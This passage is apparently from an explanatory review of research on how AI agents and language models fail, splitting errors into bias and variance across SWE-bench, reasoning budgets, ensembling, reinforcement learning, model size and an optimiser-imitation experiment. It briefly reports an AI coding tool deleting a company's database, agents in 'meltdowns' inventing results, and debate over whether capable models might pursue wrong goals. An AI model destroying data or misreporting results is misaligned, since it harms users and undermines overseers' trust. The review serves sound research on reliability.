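| Solves the task in half of its runs, changes nothing in the others | 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Solves it in half, breaks the same 8 other tests in the rest | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Solves it in half; in the rest, breaks other tests at random, so that each fails in 10% of all runs | 50% | 0.14 | 0.76 |

An agent that does nothing has a small error, because most tests already pass, and that error is the same in every run. An agent that makes changes solves some tasks but damages the program on other attempts, so its error varies more between runs. Part of the rise in o3-mini's error-incoherence may therefore reflect a change from doing too little to attempting a repair.

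The researchers also compared runs of the same task, splitting them at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although agents solved a similar proportion of tasks in both halves. The last two rows of the table show one way this could happen. Both agents solve the task equally often, but one always breaks the same features and the other breaks different ones each time. Separate results for the tests that passed before the repair and the tests that check the repair would show whether the longer runs also broke different features each time.

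The message limit complicates the comparison, because it adds variance on tasks where some runs reach it and the others succeed.

Faulty tests in the benchmark add bias, so the measured error-incoherence is probably too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct repairs. Such tests could also distort the trend across tasks if they are more common among short tasks or among long ones. The comparison within tasks is safer, because the same tests grade both halves.

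Chen and colleagues point out that many reported successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or solutions that had leaked into the training data. These successes hide real failures, whether or not those failures recur from run to run.

### What happens when small errors compound

The simplest model of a long task assumes that an agent completes each step correctly with probability s, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. A task with n steps then succeeds with probability:

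P(success) = sⁿ

With s = 0.99, the agent looks reliable on short tasks but almost never finishes long ones. Each run in this table scores 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Steps | Success rate | Bias² | Variance | Variance / Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

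Variance is greatest when the agent succeeds half the time and shrinks as failure becomes almost certain. Error-incoherence falls from the start, since for a pass-or-fail score it equals the success rate. Yet every failure in this model comes from a random mistake. At 500 steps, the agent might go wrong at step 12 in one run and at step 340 in the next, and 99% of the error would still count as bias.

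The model therefore predicts the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found on SWE-bench. Their untested explanation is that variance builds up unless something corrects it. This is true of a numerical error such as a ship's distance from its course, but bias builds up as well. Suppose each step adds an average error b and an independent random error with variance v. After n steps:

Bias² = n²b² and Variance = nv

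With b = 0.1 and v = 1, error-incoherence is 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.50 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. A small consistent error at each step eventually outweighs independent random errors. Variance can grow as fast as squared bias only if the errors are similar within a run but differ between runs, as they would if the ship's compass were off by a different amount on each voyage.

Wang and colleagues measured how success varies across three runs of the same set of tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, includes tasks in which a model controls two simulated robot arms to move coloured cubes. The table gives the average success rate at four task lengths, plus or minus the standard deviation over the three runs.

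| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.926 ± 0.064 | 0.963 ± 0.064 |
| Second | 0.407 ± 0.170 | 0.259 ± 0.064 |
| Third | 0.259 ± 0.231 | 0.111 ± 0.111 |
| Longest | 0.074 ± 0.064 | 0.037 ± 0.064 |

GPT-5-mini's runs differ most at the middle lengths and little at the shortest and longest, roughly as the compounding model predicts. But three runs are too few to show at which length they differ most. All of the figures fit a set of nine tasks at each length. If so, 0.259 ± 0.231 means that GPT-5-mini solved 4, 3 and 0 tasks in its three runs. Sonnet 4 has the same average at the second length but a much smaller deviation, which fits 3, 2 and 2 tasks solved. The difference between the two deviations could easily be chance.

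The success rate also fell too fast for independent errors to explain. If errors were independent, an agent that completes one short task 92.6% of the time would need a chain of about 34 such tasks for its success rate to fall to 7.4%. But Wang and colleagues report that the robot tasks became much harder after only minimal extensions. The longer tasks must have contained something more difficult than extra steps, such as keeping one cube in place while moving another. The models had to write the whole plan before the arms moved, so these results don't show how an agent reacts to its own mistakes.

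### Errors that follow other errors

Real agents' errors tend to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses human-checked labels that mark each step of an agent's run as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents solve tasks in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

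Clustering makes runs more uneven, since more of them contain no errors and the others contain several each. At the software-engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong over the long term. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs would contain none. With the observed clustering, a run that starts well has about a 43% chance of staying free of errors for the next 28 steps.

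These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. The data combine many tasks and models, and a hard task will produce more wrong steps throughout, including consecutive ones. To show cause, an experiment has to change what the agent sees.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more errors when they can see their own earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. They limited how many recent turns the model could see, on a task that didn't require it to remember older ones. The shorter the visible history, the longer the model kept working correctly. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. The result supports the idea that past errors cause some of the later ones, though a shorter history might also help by giving the model less text to process.

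If early mistakes lead to later ones, chance matters most near the start of a run. A run that avoids early mistakes is likely to continue well, while another run of the same task gets one step wrong and builds on it. The second run's mistakes may look consistent to someone who reads only that transcript, because they all follow from one false belief. Another run might acquire a different false belief or none, so consistency within a run is no evidence that the failure would recur.

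Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also infer in *Beyond pass@1* that errors persist, but their argument is weaker. They grouped tasks by how long a person would need and found that success fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. Mistral Nemo, a small model, solved 53.5% of the short tasks. If a medium task were equivalent to two independent short ones, the model should have solved 28.6% of the medium tasks, but it solved 12.1%.

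Persistent errors can't explain that gap. Under the formula sⁿ, a run fails after one wrong step, whether or not more follow. It seems more likely that the medium tasks had harder steps or were more than twice as long as the short ones.

### Locating the first mistake

The work of Rahman and colleagues suggests a way to find out whether an agent's failed runs share the same mistake, which outcomes alone can't show. Human annotators examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, looking for the first step where the agent went wrong. They judged each step only by what the agent knew at the time.

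After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Success depended heavily on feedback. Software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks.

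This helps explain why task length alone is a poor guide to consistency. When a program has good tests, the agent may repair a random slip before it affects the outcome, but without useful feedback the same slip can determine the outcome of the whole run.

The study did not compare the first mistakes in repeated runs of one task, but its labels could be used to do so. A researcher could collect 30 runs of each task, label the first mistake in every failed run, and calculate how often two failed runs of the same task have the same first mistake. This would distinguish an agent that fails all 30 runs by misreading the same instruction from one that makes 30 unrelated mistakes, although both have an error-incoherence of 0 on a pass-or-fail score.

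Comparing the first mistakes in different runs is difficult for two reasons. First, labelling long runs by hand is slow, and the strongest of six general-purpose AI models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A small model trained for this task did better. Second, about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, so the comparison would leave them out.

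### Variance across tasks and variance across runs

*Beyond pass@1* contains a measure that sounds as if it answers this section's question directly. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two sets of agent software. They then calculated a "variance amplification factor", which compares results on long tasks with results on short ones:

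Factor = variance of success rates across long tasks / variance of success rates across short tasks

The paper later describes the factor as a measure of run-to-run variability, but the formula compares different tasks with each other. The imaginary Model A always solves the same half of its questions and always fails the rest, so its variance is as high as possible across tasks and zero between runs. The reverse is true of Model C, which solves every question in half of its runs. A model could therefore have a high factor even if it failed the same tasks in every run.

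The four models with the highest long-task success had factors of at least 2.37, and none of the others exceeded 1.26. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability. Most of the pattern follows from the average success rates. If m is the average success rate, the two kinds of variance always add up to m(1 − m):

m(1 − m) = variance across tasks + average variance between runs of the same task

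The last column of the table is the ratio of m(1 − m) for the two groups of longer tasks to m(1 − m) for the two groups of shorter tasks. This ratio uses no information about how success varied across tasks or between runs.

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Published factor | Factor from averages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
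| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The strong models solve nearly all of the shorter tasks, which leaves little room for variance there, so any drop in success on the longer tasks produces a high ratio. The weakest model fails nearly all of the longer tasks, which leaves little room for variance on those. The ratio adds almost no information beyond the success rates, and it can't show whether a model's failures repeat. But each model attempted each task three times, so one could find out by counting how often runs of the same task have different outcomes.

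Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making sensible progress and starts to repeat itself, contradict itself or invent results. They detected these from a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent used over a few steps, and found them in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. This figure is only a rough guide, because the method can miss an agent that keeps repeating one command and can count a sensible change of plan as a meltdown.

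### What time horizons leave out

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

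The 80% time horizon is the length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, and it can be far shorter. Suppose that a model has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work and that its 50% horizon is H hours. Its success rate on a task of t hours is then:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / H)

The predicted success rate is 80% at a task length of 0.32 × H, where H is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, even though nothing about the model or the tasks changes at that length.

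The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for the model and half are hard, with 50% horizons of 64 hours and 4 hours respectively. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon is only 2.7 hours. Failures on hard tasks bring average success below 80% at fairly short task lengths, while successes on easy tasks keep it above 50% up to much longer ones.

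The 50% and 80% horizons are both averages over tasks, so even together they show how quickly success falls with task length but not whether the same tasks fail every time. At the 50% horizon, a model might succeed in half of its runs on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others. On a pass-or-fail score, error-incoherence could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 at the 50% horizon, and from 0 to 0.8 at the 80% horizon.

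Repeated runs can show whether an agent's failures are consistent. Khanal and colleagues cite an older result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated retail customer-service tasks. The model succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but in all of eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If it had the same 61% chance of success on every task, the 25% would be about 2%. If it always succeeded or always failed on each task, the 25% would be 61%. The actual result lies between these two cases. Together, the 61% and 25% figures imply that the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least 41% of the tasks. Its results on the rest could have been entirely consistent.

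## Can larger budgets, repeated sampling or training remove the variance?

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance predictably but does not change the bias. Larger reasoning budgets have had only a small effect on error-incoherence. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, but models trained this way still answer inconsistently.

### Larger reasoning budgets

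Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy on GPQA rose with the reasoning budget, while error-incoherence (variance's share of total error) fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If total error and variance's share of it both fall, variance must have shrunk by a larger proportion than Bias². For example, if Bias² fell from 0.40 to 0.36 and variance from 0.40 to 0.30, variance's share would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

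This effect was much smaller than the effect of natural variation in length, which went in the opposite direction. Both results can be true, because a larger budget gives every run more room, while a run that is long for its budget may be one where the model had difficulty.

Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help because they let a model backtrack more, abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but the result is inconclusive because the count compared different questions, and models may write "Wait" more often on questions they find hard.

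### How well do models recover from a wrong turn?

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking more directly by comparing reasoning traces for the same question, using 16 traces per question from ten models. In most models, traces in which checking and revisiting earlier steps took up a larger share of the length were less often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on mathematics. The best predictor of a wrong answer was the fraction of steps in branches the model abandoned.

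The researchers then edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. They cut off each trace after a failed branch and had the model continue eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

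| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence a model after the model backtracks. But part of the gain from deleting failed branches could come from how they chose the traces. A model's chance of success just before a branch is an average over all the ways it might continue. Traces that ended badly probably contain worse branches than usual, so deleting those branches would raise the success rate even if failed attempts did no harm in general.

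Hägele and colleagues take the result to mean that natural error correction is currently very ineffective. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) offers similar evidence from human annotators, who found that early reasoning models reflected on their work often but seldom usefully. Still, 10% to 17% of the continuations in the editing experiment recovered even with the last failed branch in place. Researchers could test the conjecture about budgets by running an open-weight model at several budgets and counting how many errors it corrects at each one.

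### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues tested *ensembling*, which combines several samples into one answer, by collecting 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question. They averaged the stated probabilities within groups of up to 32 samples, and compared ten non-overlapping groups of the same size to measure how much the averages still varied. The Brier variance fell in proportion to group size, and the bias didn't change.

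The mathematics guarantees this result if the samples are independent. Let g be the average of n samples:

g = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

The long-run average of g is f̂, the same as for single samples, so its distance from the target is also the same. Bias² therefore doesn't change. The variance of g is its mean squared distance from f̂. Squaring the sum gives n terms that each equal the variance of one sample, plus products of the deviations of two different samples. For independent samples those products average zero, so:

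Variance of g = (n × Variance) / n² = Variance / n

Error-incoherence = Variance / (Variance + n × Bias²)

The earlier question with 18 Bs, 9 Cs and 3 As had a Bias² of 0.86 and a variance of 0.54. Averaging changes its error as follows:

| Samples averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 0.24 |
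| 8 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Eight samples reduce the total error by a third, but no number of samples can bring it below 0.86.

Repeating a single prompt reduces only the sampling variance. To reduce prompt variance, the user would have to vary the prompt as well.

Using several models can reduce some of the error that is bias for any one of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied *self-consistent errors*, where a model's default answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This advantage may shrink, because larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies (Kim and colleagues, 2025, cited by Hägele and colleagues).

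### When a vote makes the answer worse

For answers that can't be averaged, the usual method is to take a vote among several samples. Voting improves accuracy when the correct answer is the most common one and reduces it otherwise. In the example, a single sample gives the correct answer, C, 30% of the time and B 60% of the time. With random tie-breaking, a vote among three samples is right 25% of the time, a vote among nine 16%, and a vote among 31 less than 4%.

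Unlike averaging, voting changes the bias. The average of many samples still gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 0.3, but a vote over many samples returns B almost every time. Bias² then rises from 0.86 towards 2 and variance falls towards 0. The total error is larger than for a single sample, which is at least sometimes right.

A reliable way to check answers would avoid this. At least one of nine samples is correct 96% of the time, so a perfect checker would reach 96% accuracy on the same samples that give the vote 16%. Software tests can sometimes serve as the checker. Disagreement between samples is a poor substitute, because it can't reveal an error that every sample shares. Tan and colleagues tested an error-detection method based on disagreement. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors,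 where 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Ensembling requires several attempts from the same starting point. A developer can give eight agents their own copies of a program and keep the repair that passes the most tests. But an agent that sends an email or transfers money changes the world on its first attempt, and better attempts don't undo that change. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider ensembling impractical for most agents that act in the world. They also cite a 2025 news report about an AI coding tool that deleted a software company's database.

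A vote *before* each action could still prevent some accidents. If an agent has a 5% chance of proposing a harmful command, a majority vote among three independent proposals lowers the chance of choosing one to about 0.7%. This triples the compute needed for each step. It also fails when the agent misread something earlier, because all three proposals build on the same mistake and are no longer independent.

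### How training concentrates a model's outputs

Training can make a single attempt behave more like the result of a vote. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. In the simplest version, a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives it, and no one checks whether the response is correct. A setting called β determines how closely the trained model must stay to the original. The ideal result is:

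New probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them. If we treat each answer in the example as a single response, B rises from 60% to 78%, C falls from 30% to 20%, and A falls from 10% to 2%. As β approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 100%. Sharpening therefore helps only where the responses the model finds more probable are also more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues found that this is often the case. Selecting the most probable of 50 responses improved results on many combinations of models and tasks.

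Reasoning models usually learn from *verifiable rewards* instead, where software checks each answer and training reinforces the correct ones. In the example, this should move C up rather than B. But it also concentrates outputs, because the model can only learn from solutions it produces. Correct solutions that are already likely come up more often, so training reinforces them more and makes them even more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct solution to reinforce.

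### Success and diversity before and after training

Researchers measure this effect by comparing *pass@1*, the average success rate of single attempts, with *pass@256*, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The table combines results from two studies of 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after 450 training steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a model after 5 and 20 passes through the training problems in the same training run. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of failed attempts that were on problems the model never solved.

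| Problems | Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Failures on never-solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training set | Before | 9.9% | 67.2% | 36% |
| | After | 42.5% | 64.3% | 62% |
| Omni-MATH, test set | Before | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34% |
| | After | 28.3% | 63.9% | 50% |
| MATH500 | Before | 34.5% | 96.2% | 6% |
| | After | 76.3% | 95.4% | 19% |
| MinervaMath and OlympiadBench | 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% | 40% |
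| | 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% | 47% |

In every comparison, single attempts succeeded more often after training, but the model solved fewer problems at least once in 256 attempts. A larger share of the remaining failures therefore came from problems it never solved. On a pass-or-fail score, all of the error on those problems is bias. This is clearest in the last comparison, where the total error hardly changed while the number of unsolved problems grew.

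Yue and colleagues also plotted how often a model solved each problem in one test. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly 0%. Output entropy also fell, for example from about 0.47 to 0.22 on one set of competition problems at the same temperature. Raising the trained model's temperature until the entropies matched did not restore the lost pass@256, so reduced randomness doesn't fully explain the loss.

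These results do not prove that error-incoherence falls during training. If the success rate on a problem rises from 10% to 50%, Bias² falls from 0.81 to 0.25, while variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Training lowers the variance share only once it has pushed most problems close to 0% or 100%. A model may also give a different wrong answer each time to a problem it never solves. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that, in another study, a form of self-training left a model with higher token entropy but lower pass@16 than reinforcement learning did. Success over many attempts is therefore not a reliable guide to how varied a model's outputs are.

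The loss of solvable problems may not be inevitable either. Yue and colleagues infer that this kind of training draws only on abilities the original model already had. Chen and colleagues disagree because, during training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's level. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can go beyond the original model's abilities if it follows a suitable curriculum, or planned sequence of problems.

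### Will a high variance share last?

Variance seems easier to remove than bias. If a task can be repeated and its results averaged, eight runs cut the variance to an eighth, using eight times the computation. No comparable method exists for bias, because someone has to find out what is wrong and change the model, the prompt or the task. If developers remove the easier error first, the remaining errors will be mostly systematic, even if today's failures are mostly variance. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which varying errors became rarer in larger models but self-consistent errors did not.

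However, the models that Hägele and colleagues tested had already been through reinforcement learning, and a large part of their error was still variance. This may be because training adds variance on some problems as it removes it on others. The model in the earlier example solves five problems in half of its runs and never solves another five, which gives a variance share of 0.17. After more training, it always solves the first five and solves the second five in half of its runs. The variance is the same size but comes from different problems, and its share has risen to 0.50. If users then replace the five mastered problems with harder ones that the model never solves, the share returns to 0.17.

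Whether failures become more systematic therefore depends on how quickly developers remove variance and how quickly users move on to harder tasks. Researchers could track this by testing each new model on tasks that it completes about half the time, since successive models master the problems in a fixed test. A steady fall in variance's share of the error from one model to the next would mean that failures were becoming more systematic.

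## Do larger models fail more consistently or less?

Larger models usually have less bias and less variance than smaller ones, so variance's share of the error rises or falls depending on which shrinks faster. In the Qwen3 family, as the models got larger, the share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, although the rise was noisy.

### Qwen3 on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and GPQA. The models share an architecture and all reason before they answer, so the effect of size is easier to isolate than in a comparison of models from different companies. The researchers again used reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty, and divided the questions into equal groups by how long the 32B model reasoned about them.

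Within each group, they fitted one power law to bias and another to variance. Under a power law, a quantity falls by the same percentage every time the number of parameters doubles:

Bias² = a × N^(−α) and Variance = c × N^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, a and c set the starting levels, and α and β determine how quickly each term falls. Dividing one by the other gives:

Variance / Bias² = (c / a) × N^(α − β)

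If α is larger than β, this ratio grows with N, so variance makes up a larger share of the error in larger models even though variance shrinks. The table shows an invented case in which α is 0.5 for all questions, while β is 0.7 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones.

| Size, relative to smallest model | Bias² | Variance, easy | Variance / Error, easy | Variance, hard | Variance / Error, hard |
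|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.038 | 0.60 |

On the hard questions, the largest model has about 90% less error than the smallest, yet its variance share is almost twice as high.

As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every question group, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias. The pattern was the same on GPQA as on MMLU. Reasoning length still predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

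The way the researchers grouped the questions may have contributed to the rise. A question can land in the hardest group, the one with the longest reasoning, because the 32B model was uncertain about it, and that uncertainty would also make the model's answers vary. Smaller models may have been no more uncertain about that question than about others, in which case the group would contain questions that the largest model in particular answers inconsistently. Reasoning lengths correlated across the Qwen3 sizes, which limits this effect. Grouping the questions by the smallest model's reasoning length would test for it.

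Extending the fitted lines far beyond 32 billion parameters would also be unwise. Questions that are hard for these models may be easy for a much stronger one, and the variance share on those questions might then start to fall, as it did on the easy questions.

### When steadier answers raise the variance share

The variance share can rise without a model's answers becoming less steady. Suppose a smaller model again answers the earlier four-option question, where C is correct, with B 60% of the time, C 30% and A 10%. A larger model answers C 70% of the time and B 30%.

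| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples agree | 46% | 58% |
| Two wrong samples agree | 76% | 100% |
| Brier variance | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Brier variance share | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| KL variance share | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The larger model gives the same answer more often than the smaller one, and its wrong answers are always the same. It still scores as less coherent on both versions of error-incoherence, because bias falls much more than variance from the smaller model to the larger.

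This could produce much of the Qwen3 pattern. On hard questions, a larger model may be the first in its family to choose the correct letter more often than any other letter, and the KL measure then reclassifies all the remaining error on that question as variance. On easy questions, even small models usually favour the correct letter, so there is little error left to reclassify. Larger models make fewer random slips on these questions, so a larger share of their error comes from the few they always miss, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

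*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) re-measured the effect of model size and identified this property of the KL measure as the central problem. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But in every family, all four alternative measures it tried were lower in the largest model than in the smallest. Hägele and colleagues' figures may still correctly describe what the error consists of, but they are poor evidence that larger models behave less predictably.

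### Gemma 3 and Llama 3

Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Neither is a reasoning model, so the researchers had to prompt them to write out their steps. On GPQA, they also removed the example questions from the prompt, because the examples contained no reasoning and the models tended to answer the same way.

In the hardest group of MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. On GPQA, it tended to rise with size in the hardest group. RobertM pointed out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose only slightly in the hardest.

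The results for these two families are harder to interpret than Qwen3's because of unreadable replies, which the researchers scored as if the model had given every option equal probability. Small models probably produced more of these replies than large ones, and if so, part of the apparent effect of size is due to formatting.

Evidence from two other sets of models suggests that larger models fail more consistently. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became rarer with size in Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama models (1 to 70 billion), while self-consistent errors did not. This resembles the Qwen3 result on easy questions. Tan and colleagues didn't separate easy questions from hard ones in this comparison, so the trend could differ on the hardest ones.

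### Small models that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues saw a much clearer rise with model size in an artificial task. They trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a function. They wanted to know whether a model learns the right target before or after it learns to pursue a target reliably.

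The function was a bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the bowl's shape. A had a condition number of 50, so the bowl was long and narrow, curving 50 times as sharply in the direction where it curves most as in the direction where it curves least. The optimiser used *steepest descent*, moving a fixed distance of 0.005 at each step in the direction in which the function fell fastest.

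The researchers recorded 20,000 of the optimiser's paths, each 4,096 steps long, from random starting points around the minimum. This gave them about 80 million examples of a position and the step that followed it. They wrote the numbers as strings of digits and signs, then trained transformers with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position, one symbol at a time.

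During training, the models always saw positions from the optimiser's real paths. In the test, they had to live with their own mistakes. Each model started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps from each, adding its predicted step to its position and continuing from there. The researchers then compared the final positions, z, with the minimum:

Bias² = ‖z̄ − b‖² and Variance = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

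The average final position is z̄, and the distances give more weight to the directions in which the bowl is steep.

Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the error in the larger models. This share, the error-incoherence, also rose along each path at every model size. It levelled off at a lower value in the smaller models because they eventually got stuck and could no longer follow the path, which reduced the spread of their positions. The larger models followed the optimiser for longer, and the largest matched its path almost perfectly. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they become reliable optimisers.

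The variance in this experiment is the spread over 4,096 starting points, which is a different quantity from the variance in the language-model tests. The researchers ran the transformers at a temperature of 0, so a model always chose its most likely symbol, and the same starting point always led to the same final position. If they had treated each starting point as a task and repeated it 30 times, the variance would have been 0 and all the error would have been bias, whatever the size of the model.

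Low bias across starting points also doesn't prove a model has learned the target. Suppose a one-dimensional function has its minimum at 0, and a model starts once from −1 and once from 1. If it never moves, its average final position is 0, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 1, although it has learned nothing. A model that always ends at 0.5 has a smaller total error, but all of it is bias. The largest transformers clearly did more than stand still, since they followed the optimiser's path, but bias and variance alone can't show whether a model has the right objective.

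The optimiser probably adds some variance. Because it always moves by 0.005, it can't settle at the minimum and keeps stepping across it. A perfect imitation would therefore end at positions scattered closely around the minimum, with little bias and some variance. As the models get better at copying the optimiser, their variance share should approach the optimiser's own, which may be close to 1. Researchers could measure this effect by calculating the bias and variance of the optimiser's final positions.

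### The dispute over the size claim

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* states that larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller ones "in several settings". RobertM called this claim selective in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He read most of the experiments as showing that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. His main exceptions were the optimiser task and Gemma 3, and he dismissed the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise.

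RobertM originally claimed this for "almost every" experiment. He corrected the wording after a commenter objected that the frontier models had no clear order, since Claude Sonnet 4 was more coherent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less on others. The commenter appears to be David Johnston, whom RobertM credits with prompting his edits.

They also disagreed about what the optimiser task shows. RobertM argued that a small model's bias reflects a lack of ability rather than an inclination towards the wrong goal, because a small transformer that gets stuck on the side of the bowl isn't trying to reach that spot. He concluded that the experiment provides almost no evidence about highly capable systems that might have harmful aims.

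The commenter replied that RobertM had ignored the main result, which was that bias fell faster than variance. If models became effective optimisers before they learned the right target, the commenter argued, they should go through a stage of consistently pursuing the wrong one, with high bias and low variance. He took the faster fall in bias as evidence that they learn the right target first. He wasn't sure how good a test the experiment was, and he left open how strong the evidence is.

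The commenter is right that the order in which bias and variance fall could be informative. But this task gave the models little chance to acquire a wrong target, because all 20,000 training paths led towards the same correct one. A better test would include some ambiguity, such as training paths that fit two possible targets and test positions that distinguish them. Larger models might or might not then reach the wrong target more reliably, but we would learn more about wrong goals from either result than we can from the existing experiment.

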